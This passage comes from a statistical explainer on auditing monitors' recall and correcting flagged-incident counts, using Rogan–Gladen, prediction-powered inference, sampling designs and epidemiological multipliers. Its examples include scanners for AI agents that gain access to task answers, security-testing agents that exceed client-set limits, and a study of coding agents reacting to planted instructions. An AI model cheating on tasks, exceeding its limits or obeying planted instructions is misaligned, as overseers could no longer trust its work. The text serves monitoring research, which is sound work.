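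Measuring recall requires reading far more transcripts, because only those that contain an incident help. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 verified positives, which would give a lower bound of about 78% for a scanner with a true recall of 85%. Finding 100 positives by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts at a prevalence of 10%, and 40,000 at the 0.25% prevalence in the company example. An auditor who wants an equally tight bound for each of several categories needs 100 positives in each. Mohl and colleagues found fewer than 100 positives for each of the four flaws, even after oversampling flagged transcripts.

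Splitting the transcripts into flagged and unflagged reduces the work, because the company already knows how many incidents it caught. To measure a recall of 60% to within about ten points, it needs to find roughly 22 misses, which requires reviewing 22,000 unflagged transcripts. A plain random sample of all transcripts would need about 37,000 for the same precision.

Reviewers also miss incidents. If they overlook one in five in the unflagged sample of the worked example, that sample should contain nearly 4 misses rather than the 3 they found, and the monitor's recall is about 55% instead of 60%. One way to measure this is to mix in transcripts with known misbehaviour, unannounced, and count how many the reviewers catch.

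More reviewers per record also help a little. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three people had a recall about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer, as judged by policy experts. A majority vote of three language models had a recall 5 points lower than the single reviewer in one policy area and 0.4 points lower in the other. Models that accurate could reasonably do the first reading of a large audit sample. But a model that resembles the monitor may overlook the same incidents, and the audit would then overstate recall. People should therefore label a random part of the sample themselves, including records in which the model found nothing.

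### Sampling where misses are likely

Most unflagged records are harmless, so an auditor can avoid much unproductive reading by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Weighting each sampled record by the inverse of its selection probability corrects for the uneven sampling.

Pinterest does this with a risk score, another model's estimate of how likely a post is to break the rules. Dobi and colleagues make each post's chance of selection proportional to

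views × (score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky posts, and ε is a small number that gives every post some chance of selection, however low its score. The system then weights each post as in step 5, so the score affects which posts get a label but doesn't bias the estimate. This method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

Favouring risky records too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, about as much as tripling the number of labels would. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

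A standard warning sign is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 1.2, even though reviewers read 100 records. In the simulation with γ = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the actual sample size.

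An audit can use the monitor's own suspicion score as the risk score, since it is already available, but that score will be lowest for the incidents the monitor missed most completely. The estimate remains right on average because those records still have some chance of selection, but most samples will contain none of them and a few will contain one with a huge weight. A score from a different kind of model, or from simple facts such as transcript length and the tools the agent used, is more likely to lead reviewers to these misses.

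A simpler method is to divide the unflagged records into a few piles by score and decide how many to read from each. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number of records from each pile proportional to

size of the pile × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of records in the pile that contain a missed incident. Large piles get more labels, and so do piles in which the outcome is less predictable.

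Suppose 18,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts in the worked example have a medium suspicion score, and 4% of these, or 720, contain a missed incident. The other 980,000 have low scores, and 278 of them contain a missed incident. The company can read at most 3,000 transcripts.

| Method | Middling scores | Low scores | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 54 | 2,946 | 576 |
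| Equal numbers | 1,500 | 1,500 | 436 |
| Neyman allocation | 528 | 2,472 | 366 |

A simple random sample would have to be about 2.5 times as large to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Even with Neyman allocation, about half of audits would find no misses in the low-scoring pile, and would put recall near 68% instead of 60%.

Neyman allocation also requires the miss rates the audit is meant to measure, but a rough guess is often good enough. *Two-phase and family-based designs for next-generation sequencing studies*, which deals with the same problem in genetics, notes that sampling equal numbers from each group may be nearly optimal. In the table, equal numbers do clearly better than a simple random sample but would need about 40% more labels to match the optimum.

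An audit can also collect its labels in stages. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* tests designs that collect 1,000 labels in four waves of 250, so that the results of each wave can guide the next. Some of these designs also divide the labels among the different quantities being estimated. An audit with several categories needs a similar division, because the best allocation for estimating total misses can leave a rare category with almost no labels. *Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* recommends that epidemiologists oversample the rarest categories. To measure its cameras' recall for cyclists, a city could have reviewers watch one clip in 20 from junctions with busy cycle lanes and one in 500 from other junctions.

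### Substitutes for an audit

Because audits are expensive, companies often test their monitors on incidents they already have. These tests help find weaknesses, but the recall they produce can be far from the monitor's recall on real traffic.

Synthetic incidents usually make recall look too high, because people tend to write misbehaviour that is easy to recognise. Mohl and colleagues made artificial transcripts in which an agent had access to the answer. When they told the agent to reveal this, for example by announcing it, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript, but these transcripts were much less realistic. When they only supplied the answer, the agent often ignored it and did the task honestly, sometimes failing. Counting all of the transcripts in this second group as violations would make recall look too low, because many contained no violation.

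Recall can also look too low if the designers make the incidents unusually hard. Anthropic selected one of its test sets for stealthiness, but its monitor still flagged 96% of it. *DataTrace* (2026), a test in another field where AI agents had to find the cause of faults in data systems, shows that real cases can be easier than artificial ones even when nobody made the artificial ones hard on purpose.

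| Model | Success on artificial faults | Success on real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |

The real faults were almost all logic errors with no visible symptom, while the synthetic ones were a broad mix. There were only ten real incidents, and finding a cause is a different task from flagging a transcript. Still, the models ranked in the same order on both sets even though their success rates differed widely between the two, so synthetic incidents may be safer for comparing monitors than for estimating recall.

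Measuring recall against staff reports usually makes it look too high, because staff tend to notice the same obvious cases as the monitor. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), traced cases of harm that an earlier review of Medicare patients had identified. Hospitals' reporting systems had captured only half of them, in many cases because staff did not regard the event as harm or did not normally record that kind of event. A monitor that caught every case in the hospitals' systems and none of the others would seem to have a recall of 100% when its true recall was 50%.

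The bias goes the other way when staff see something that the monitor can't detect. For example, staff didn't need a transcript to notice that their computing jobs had disappeared. If most staff reports were like this, a test based on them would understate the monitor's recall for ordinary incidents.

Test sets built from earlier flags have the most predictable bias. If every incident in the set came from the monitor's own flags, the monitor's recall on that set is 100% by construction. A mixed set has a weaker version of the same problem. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that researchers overestimate recall and underestimate specificity when they verify positive results more often than negative ones and leave out the unverified cases. Anthropic notes that the real transcripts in its tests were "often" found independently of the monitor. The rest presumably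 were not, so even the modest 5 out of 7 may be somewhat too high.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports this mistake in its own checking. The study used a simple text search to mark messages in which an agent did certain things, such as pointing out a planted instruction. The first round of checking covered only the marks that the search had made, so it could not reveal what the search had missed. Later rounds showed that the search had found only 16 of the 27 messages that pointed out the planted instruction. Some of these rounds also relied on text searches, so even 27 may be too low.

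A test set made from an old monitor's flags can make a new monitor look better or worse than it is. A new version that resembles the old one will score well, while one that catches quite different incidents may score poorly because those incidents aren't in the test set. Adding the misses from each audit to the test set reduces this bias, provided that the company keeps their sampling weights. Without the weights, the few hundred incidents that the old monitor caught easily would still count for far more than the handful it missed.

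## Correcting counts with measured error rates

An audit measures a monitor's error rates on one batch of records. The monitor flags new records every week, but few organisations can repeat the audit that often. If the error rates stay the same, a short formula converts each new flag rate into an estimate of the true rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Write p for the flag rate and, as before, θ for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, so that p = θr + (1 − θ)f. The right-hand side equals f + θ(r − f). Subtract f, divide by r − f, and the result is

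θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the flag rate minus the rate the monitor would have if there were no incidents. The denominator is the probability that the monitor flags an incident minus the probability that it flags a harmless record. If people check every flag and discard the false ones, f is zero and the formula reduces to dividing the flag rate by recall.

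Among the scanners that Mohl and colleagues audited, the one for access to the answer had a recall of 0.70, and the one for unclear answer formats had a recall of 0.25. Suppose their specificities are 0.84 and 0.97, respectively, and they flag 18% and 5% of a new batch of transcripts.

| | Access to the answer | Unclear answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.03 |
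| Flag rate | 18% | 5% |
| Corrected rate | 0.02 / 0.54 = 3.7% | 0.02 / 0.22 = 9.1% |

In the raw figures, access to the answer appears more than three times as common as unclear formats, but after correction it is less than half as common. The access scanner would flag 16% of transcripts even if none had the flaw, so real flaws account for little of the 18% it flagged. The format scanner raises few false alarms but misses three out of four unclear formats.

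The corrected figures depend heavily on the error rates. The 95% interval for the format scanner's recall runs from 0.13 to 0.51, which gives corrected rates from 20% down to 4%. For the access scanner, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. If it were 15% instead of 16%, the corrected rate would be 5.5%, and at 18% it would be zero. A small error in the false-alarm rate f changes the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in recall r, or 26 times as much here. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* and conclude that accurate false-alarm rates matter most when failures are rare.

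The choice of test set can matter just as much. On the development set, the access scanner had a recall of 0.53 and a specificity of 0.93. Correcting an 18% flag rate with those values gives 24%, not 3.7%.

The ranking reversed only because the scanners have different error rates. If every category had the same r and f, the corrected rate would rise in a straight line with the flag rate and the order could not change. The same applies to rankings of AI models. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models working as security-testing agents stayed within limits set by a client. A model judge looked for violations, and the researchers corrected its verdicts using the same recall (100%) and specificity (90.5%) for all eight models. The share of runs without a violation rose from 70.0% to 77.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 34.4% to 38.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6,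 but the ranking of the eight models did not change. If the judge raises false alarms more often for some models than for others, this correction does not fix any resulting errors in the ranking.

### Putting the error rates' uncertainty into the interval

A confidence interval based only on the number of records is far too narrow, because r and f are estimates too. Three common methods account for their uncertainty.

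The delta method treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate, so that the separate sources of error add up. For n monitored records, and error rates measured on m₁ incidents and m₀ harmless records,

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Suppose each scanner reads 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers measured its error rates on 60 transcripts with the flaw and 300 without. The access scanner's raw rate is 18%, give or take 0.8 points, but its corrected rate is 3.7%, give or take 7.6 points. About 95% of the corrected rate's variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, and only 1% from uncertainty in recall. The format scanner's corrected rate is 9.1%, give or take 9.4 points. The two corrected intervals overlap heavily, so the data don't establish that the ranking reverses, but they don't support the raw ranking either.

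The access scanner would benefit most from additional harmless transcripts, which are the easier kind to find. With 3,000 instead of 300, its interval would run from about 0.9% to 6.5%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a refined version for language-model judges. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each sample that measures an error rate, make a similar adjustment to the flag count, and cut off the interval at 0 and 1. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

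The bootstrap replaces the algebra with repeated resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a classifier to find similar pairs of review comments. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew 82 papers at random with replacement and recalculated the classifier's flag rate. It also drew a new recall and a new specificity, based on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs that people had labelled, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Drawing whole papers rather than single pairs matters because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other.

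A bootstrap cannot produce an error that the labelled sample doesn't contain. In the ScopeBench audit, an expert labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not. The judge had flagged all 36 violations the expert found, so every resample would give a recall of 100%. But the 50 unflagged runs represented 882, and finding no violations among them is compatible with a recall of about 82%.

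A Bayesian interval handles this better. It starts with a prior distribution for each rate and updates it with the labels. With a flat prior, the recall of a scanner that caught 42 of 60 flaws follows a Beta(43, 19) distribution, and a scanner that caught 60 of 60 still has some chance of missing the next one. If prevalence also has a prior restricted to values between 0 and 1, its estimate can't be negative. The drawback is that the prior influences the answer when there are few labels.

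Shen and colleagues instead use the same Beta distributions to restrict recall and the false-alarm rate to their 75% intervals, then find the prevalence that best fits the human labels and the judge's verdicts together. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't restrict the rates, and by up to about 30% when they applied the method separately to high- and low-confidence verdicts. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. But a 75% interval excludes the true rate about a quarter of the time, which biases the estimate.

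### When the estimator breaks down

The formula divides by r − f, which equals recall plus specificity minus one and is known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags incidents no more often than harmless records. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error in the estimate of 1.9 points when J is 0.54, 4.5 points when it is 0.22 and 20 points when it is 0.05. The formula is undefined when J is zero, and when J is negative, a higher flag rate lowers the estimate.

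Low values of J occur in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. One of the judges had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference was −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53.

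A corrected rate can have a wide interval if the judge's recall is low, even when the judge raises few false alarms. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) measured how often language models give authoritarian answers. They counted an answer as authoritarian only if three model judges agreed, which kept the false-alarm rate to 0.03 but also reduced recall to 0.38. For the Russian model GigaChat, the corrected rate on open-ended survey questions was 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%.

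The estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, which can happen by chance if incidents are rare. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this for any flag rate below 3.2%, its classifier's false-alarm rate. In ScopeBench, the estimate for one model, Trinity, was also negative. The judge flagged 16 of the 172 Trinity runs it reviewed, or 9.3%, just below its overall false-alarm rate of 9.5%. The correction therefore treats all 16 as false alarms, although the expert had agreed with 72% of the judge's flags in the audit. More likely, the judge's false-alarm rate was lower for Trinity than overall.

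Replacing negative estimates with zero also biases totals upward. If ten categories have a true rate of zero, about half of their estimates will be slightly negative and half slightly positive, so they will sum to roughly zero. If the negative ones are replaced with zero, the sum will be too high. An analyst should therefore keep the negative values for further calculations, even if the published table shows zeros.

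The formula cannot correct a flag rate of zero, as Zhang and colleagues point out for the batch in which their pass-or-fail check flagged nothing. The estimate is then zero or negative for any useful monitor, whatever its error rates. For a flag rate of 10%, they calculate that between 29% and 56% of conversations would have a defect. That range is only illustrative, because they assumed the specificity and used a recall measured on recurring problems rather than single conversations.

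### Incidents filed under the wrong category

Applying the formula to each category separately treats a car event filed under "pedestrian" as a pedestrian false alarm. But the number of these errors depends on the number of car events. If car events double, the false-alarm rate for pedestrians rises, and the old correction is no longer accurate. Correcting all the categories together solves this problem. This requires a confusion matrix, a table of how often the monitor files each kind of event under each category.

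This example again uses the city's first year, with 100 pedestrian and 300 car near-collisions, but the monitor now mislabels some of each type as the other.

| | Pedestrian events | Car events |
|---|---|---|
| Filed as pedestrian | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Filed as car | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Missed | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The monitor reports 40 + 15 = 55 pedestrian events and 10 + 255 = 265 car events. An analyst who knows the table and these two counts, but not the true numbers P and C, can write

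0.40 × P + 0.05 × C = 55

0.10 × P + 0.85 × C = 265

Multiplying the upper equation by 0.85 and the lower one by 0.05, then subtracting, removes C and leaves 0.335 × P = 33.5, so P is 100. Putting that into the lower equation gives C = 255 / 0.85 = 300. If the analyst had only divided 55 by 0.40 and 265 by 0.85, the result would have been 138 pedestrian and 312 car events.

The number 0.335 is the determinant of the matrix, 0.40 × 0.85 − 0.05 × 0.10. It plays the same role as J in the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is the special case where the two categories are "incident" and "harmless". When the determinant is near zero, the monitor classifies both kinds of event in nearly the same way, and small errors in the counts produce much larger errors in the estimates.

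Suppose, for example, that the cameras can hardly tell pedestrians from cyclists at night.

| | Pedestrian events | Cyclist events |
|---|---|---|
| Filed as pedestrian | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Filed as cyclist | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Missed | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The determinant is 0.45 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.04. With 100 events of each kind, the monitor should report 85 pedestrian and 75 cyclist events, and solving the equations recovers the 100 of each. If chance moves five reports from cyclist to pedestrian, making the counts 90 and 70, the solution becomes 200 pedestrian events and no cyclist events. In the pedestrian and car example, moving five reports changes the solution only from 100 pedestrian and 300 car events to about 113 and 293.

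The total number of night-time events is 200 in both cases because the monitor misses 20% of each kind. The data therefore support a combined figure for pedestrians and cyclists but not separate ones. When a monitor confuses two categories, merging them is often the most defensible correction, although it hides the difference between them. If the miss rates for pedestrians and cyclists differed, the combined figure would also depend on the proportion of each.

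To account for false alarms, the matrix needs another column for harmless records. It grows quickly as categories are added. With five kinds of incident plus "harmless", reviewers have to estimate 30 rates. Some of these estimates will be based on only a few incidents, so their intervals need the same bootstrap or Bayesian methods as before. The simple matrix also assumes that each record has one true category, so records that contain several incidents need further care.

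### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach doesn't need recall or the false-alarm rate at all. Reviewers label a random sample of the same records, and the analyst uses the sample to measure how far the monitor's rate is from theirs:

estimate = monitor's rate on all records + average of (human label − monitor label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. When the monitor's labels are subtracted from the human labels, a miss adds one to the sum of differences and a false alarm subtracts one. Statisticians call this correction method prediction-powered inference, because the monitor's predictions supply most of the data and the human labels remove their bias.

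In the previous section's worked audit, reviewers made a weighted version of this correction by removing 500 false alarms from the 2,000 flags and adding an estimated 998 misses. The next example uses a plain random sample, which needs no weights. The access scanner flags 18% of 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers label another 500 transcripts from the same population, and the scanner processes those too.

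| | Flaw | No flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 75 | 88 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 406 | 412 |
| Total | 19 | 481 | 500 |

With 6 misses and 75 false alarms, the average difference is (6 − 75)/500, or −13.8 percentage points, so the estimate is 18 − 13.8 = 4.2%. Here is how this estimate compares with other ways of using the same 500 labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
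|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.8% | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6% | ±6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.2% | ±3.4 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 3.9% | ±1.6 points |

In this case the scanner's 10,000 verdicts make the estimate worse than ignoring the scanner altogether. Its false alarms are so common that measuring them adds more noise than its verdicts remove. The tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids this problem by choosing how much to rely on the monitor:

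estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (monitor's rate on all records − monitor's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary version, and with λ = 0 it ignores the monitor. The best value of λ depends on how closely the monitor's verdicts follow the human labels. Here the best value is about 0.13, and adding the scanner barely improves on using the reviewers' labels alone. A scanner with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce the variance by about three quarters, as if the reviewers had labelled four times as many transcripts.

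The Rogan–Gladen interval is so wide partly because the method uses the labels only to measure the error rates. Reviewers found 19 flaws in 500 random transcripts, which is direct evidence about prevalence, but the method ignores it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with random labels and large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference does at least as well as any standard alternative for yes-or-no labels. A maximum likelihood estimate, which fits prevalence and both error rates together, performs equally well.

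They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using between 414 and 494 human choices for each pair. Two model judges predicted these choices, and a random 10% of the human choices served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width, in percentage points |
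|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27 to 30 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

An interval 76 points wide barely narrows down a win rate. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each pair had fewer than 50 labels. In Lee and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena data, which used different models and a different judge, the Rogan–Gladen 95% intervals were only 18 to 27 points wide.

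### Which method needs which assumption

Chen and Lee and their colleagues agree on the mathematics, though their results favour different methods. The choice of method depends mainly on where the labels come from.

Prediction-powered inference requires labels for a random sample from the same population as the records it corrects. It still works when recall differs between easy and hard cases, because the sample contains both in roughly the same proportions as the population. Rogan–Gladen can use labels from a population with a different prevalence, as long as recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both populations.

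Suppose a company labelled transcripts in a month when the true rate was 3.7%, and the rate rose to 10% the next month. This table shows what each method would estimate on average if the scanner's recall stays at 0.70, and if it falls to 0.40 because the flaws have become harder to spot. The false-alarm rate stays at 0.16 in both cases.

| | Recall stays at 0.70 | Recall falls to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
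| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen, old error rates | 10% | 4.4% |
| Prediction-powered, old labels | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| Prediction-powered, new labels | 10% | 10% |

With old labels, ordinary prediction-powered inference subtracts the same 14.3 points as the month before, so it measures only about half of the increase. Lee and colleagues found this kind of bias in simulations where the true rate was 50% but the rate in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased because Lee and colleagues held the judge's error rates constant.

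Fiedler's biology comparison shows how badly that assumption can fail. Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. When he applied Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind, so the correction more than doubled the error. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model, put Gemma 15 points ahead, but the true lead lay just outside its interval.

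As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as long and short answers, and correcting each group's count before adding the counts up. This works if the monitor's errors depend on something the analyst can observe, but not if the incidents themselves have become subtler.

A company that publishes a statistic regularly is therefore safer labelling a small new random sample each period and combining those labels with the monitor's verdicts through the tuned method. Rogan–Gladen is more useful between audits, or when only someone else's flag rate is available. Neither method can make up for the shortage of labelled incidents in rare categories.

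### A correction of UK police logs

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows how much such corrections can change a ranking. Relins and Birks wanted to know how often a UK police force dealt with people in four kinds of difficulty. They split 2,977 incident logs into 3,850 segments of up to 400 words. A small language model, running on a secure computer, rated each segment five times for evidence of each difficulty. People then reviewed 250 segments.

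| Share of logs with any evidence | Raw | Adjusted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

After correction, substance misuse and alcohol dependence swap ranks. The model often treated a single mention of drug use as a sign of long-term abuse, and it confused drinking with illegal drugs. Reviewers agreed with only 16 of the 34 reviewed segments that it rated as strong evidence of substance misuse, compared with 25 of 26 for alcohol. But correction raised the share of logs with strong evidence of mental ill health from 12.1% to 17.1%, because reviewers upgraded many segments that the model had rated too low.

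Relins and Birks calculated how likely each human label was for a given model label. This is the reverse of recall, so their method differs from Rogan–Gladen. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled the 250 reviews, recalculated these probabilities, relabelled all the segments using them and counted the logs. Like prediction-powered inference, this method needs reviews from the same population. If drug use were more common in another force's logs, a larger share of the model's drug labels would be correct, so that force couldn't reuse the probabilities.

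The new order of substance misuse and alcohol dependence is less certain than the table suggests. The two intervals overlap slightly, and they probably understate the uncertainty. Reviewers saw the model's label when they judged each segment, so they may have deferred to it. They also found no missed cases among the 166 segments the model had labelled as having no evidence of substance misuse, and resampling those reviews can never produce one. If 1% of segments with that label were missed cases, the adjusted figure would rise by nearly a percentage point. Reviewers also checked every segment for all four difficulties, even if it was chosen because of only one, so the sample for each difficulty was not fully random.

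Using the police's own labels as the reference would have taken less work, but correcting the model to match them would have replaced its errors with those of the control-room staff. Staff had marked only 34 logs for drugs, and the model labelled 11 of those as having no evidence of substance misuse. It also labelled 220 logs as having strong evidence of mental ill health when staff had not marked them for it. Relins and Birks read some of the disputed logs and found that many of those marked only by staff were prank calls, dropped calls or traffic incidents. Those marked only by the model often explicitly mentioned a mental health condition.

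## Multipliers for incidents lost at each stage of a monitoring pipeline

An audit sample measures what a monitor misses among the records it reads. Incidents can also drop out of the count earlier, if the monitor never reads the record, or later, if a filter or reviewer discards a correct flag. Many cases of infectious disease are similarly lost somewhere between the infection and the national total. Epidemiologists estimate the loss at each stage and multiply the reported count to compensate.

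### The surveillance pyramid

Epidemiologists picture the stages as a pyramid. The base is everyone with the infection. The levels above it are, from bottom to top, those who fall ill, those who see a doctor, those whom the doctor tests and correctly diagnoses, and those whose diagnosis reaches the public health agency.

*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) divides the losses into two kinds. Under-ascertainment occurs when infected people never seek medical care, perhaps because they have no symptoms, feel only slightly ill or can't afford a doctor. Under-reporting occurs when people seek care but never enter the statistics, because the doctor orders no test, the test misses the infection or nobody files a report. Better reporting by doctors reduces only the second kind.

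The multiplier for a stage is one divided by the share of cases that get through it. In an example from Gibbons and colleagues, 90% of infected people fall ill, 60% of those see a doctor, and 55% of those enter the statistics. An agency with 1,000 reports would divide by 0.55, then 0.60, then 0.90, to estimate about 3,370 infections.

| Level of the pyramid | Share that reaches the next level | Multiplier | Estimated cases |
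|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | – | – | 1,000 |
| Saw a doctor | 55% | 1.82 | 1,818 |
| Fell ill | 60% | 1.67 | 3,030 |
| Infected | 90% | 1.11 | 3,367 |

The agency captures 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55, or about 30%, of infections, so the overall multiplier is about 3.4. The multiplier for estimating how many people fell ill leaves out the 0.90 and is 3.0.

Different methods can give very different multipliers for the same disease. Gibbons and colleagues collected published estimates for salmonella and campylobacter, two bacteria that cause food poisoning. These are the UK estimates.

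| Method | Salmonella | Campylobacter |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier community study | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Later community study | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Earlier study of returning travellers | 4.3 | 11 |
| Later study of returning travellers | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Stage-by-stage reconstruction | 40 | 52 |

In the later community study, researchers asked a sample of people every week whether they had been ill, and tested those who had. The traveller studies used infections in Swedish tourists to estimate how common a disease was in the countries they had visited. The reconstruction multiplied the losses at each stage and produced a far higher figure than the other studies. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that it may have counted some cases twice because it was so thorough. The much lower figures from the community studies make double counting a serious possibility.

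The traveller studies gave multipliers for campylobacter ranging from 0.4 in Sweden and Finland to tens of thousands in Bulgaria and Greece. Neither extreme is much use for correcting a count, because a multiplier of 0.4 would mean that a country reports more cases than occur, and with Bulgaria's multiplier of 39,000, one extra report adds 39,000 cases to the estimate.

Multipliers can also vary widely with severity. In an Australian study, the multiplier for salmonella was 1.8 for people who had bloody diarrhoea for at least five days, and 143 for people who had non-bloody diarrhoea for one or two days. Applying the overall multiplier of 7 to the severe group would make severe illness look almost four times as common as it is.

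### One multiplier for each disease

Researchers who lack a multiplier for one disease sometimes borrow one from another. An American estimate multiplied reported cases of both salmonella and campylobacter by 38. Researchers cannot use a shared multiplier like this to tell which disease is more common.

van Lier, McDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011*, instead chose multipliers disease by disease, and for some diseases by age or sex. They then estimated the years of healthy life that people lose to each disease through illness and early death. The case numbers below are annual averages.

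| Disease | Reported cases | Multiplier | Estimated infections | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter | 7,452 | 13 | 95,420 | 3,314 |
| Whooping cough | 6,353 | 22 to 25 | 155,480 | 3,235 |
| Listeria | 72 | 1 | 72 | 158 |
| *E. coli* O157 | 60 | 35 | 2,128 | 138 |

Listeria and *E. coli* O157 have similar reported counts, but *E. coli* O157 causes about 30 times as many infections. Weighting the infections by harm makes the two totals similar again, because a listeria infection is usually much more serious.

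Correcting for only some of the losses can produce a worse ranking than correcting for none, as campylobacter and whooping cough show. The laboratories that report campylobacter serve only 52% of the population, and the figure of 7,452 cases a year already allows for this. The laboratories themselves must have reported about 3,900 cases a year, fewer than the 6,353 reported for whooping cough. Correcting for coverage alone puts campylobacter first, but correcting for the remaining losses as well puts whooping cough first again.

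In this study, the uncertainty interval for healthy years lost to whooping cough runs only from 3,219 to 3,251, compared with 1,286 to 6,872 for campylobacter. The whooping cough interval is narrow because van Lier and colleagues treated the disease's multipliers as exact, which leaves out any uncertainty in them. They think their estimate of the whooping cough burden is probably too high because the model's death rate does not vary with age. The model implies 29 deaths a year from whooping cough, when the official count was 2 in five years.

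A study of dengue, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, shows how to include uncertainty in the multipliers. In *Estimating dengue under-reporting in Puerto Rico using a multiplier model*, Shankar, Rodríguez-Acosta and colleagues (2018) gave most stages a range of plausible values. For example, they assumed that doctors submitted samples for between 51% and 62% of suspected cases outside hospital. They calculated the overall multiplier 10,000 times, each time drawing a random value from each range.

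The multiplier ranged from 5 to 9 for hospital patients and from 21 to 115 for other patients. It varied from year to year because the laboratories' mix of tests and the share of inconclusive results changed. One of the two tests detected about 98% of infections and the other about 56%. A fixed multiplier would have made these laboratory changes look like changes in the disease.

### Lyme disease in Finland

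Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks spread, leaves antibodies in the blood for years. A blood survey can therefore reveal infections that never entered the statistics. Olsen, Angulo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Number of Symptomatic Lyme Borreliosis Cases in Adults in Finland*, used such surveys to calculate a multiplier for each region. (The researchers work for the drug company Pfizer, and their paper calls for a Lyme vaccine.)

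In the Central region, 6.12% of the 817,225 adults aged 30 or over, or about 50,000 people, had antibodies in 2011. Olsen and colleagues assumed that half of infections cause no symptoms and that antibodies remain detectable for ten years. The number of new cases with symptoms each year is then

50,000 × 0.5 / 10 ≈ 2,500

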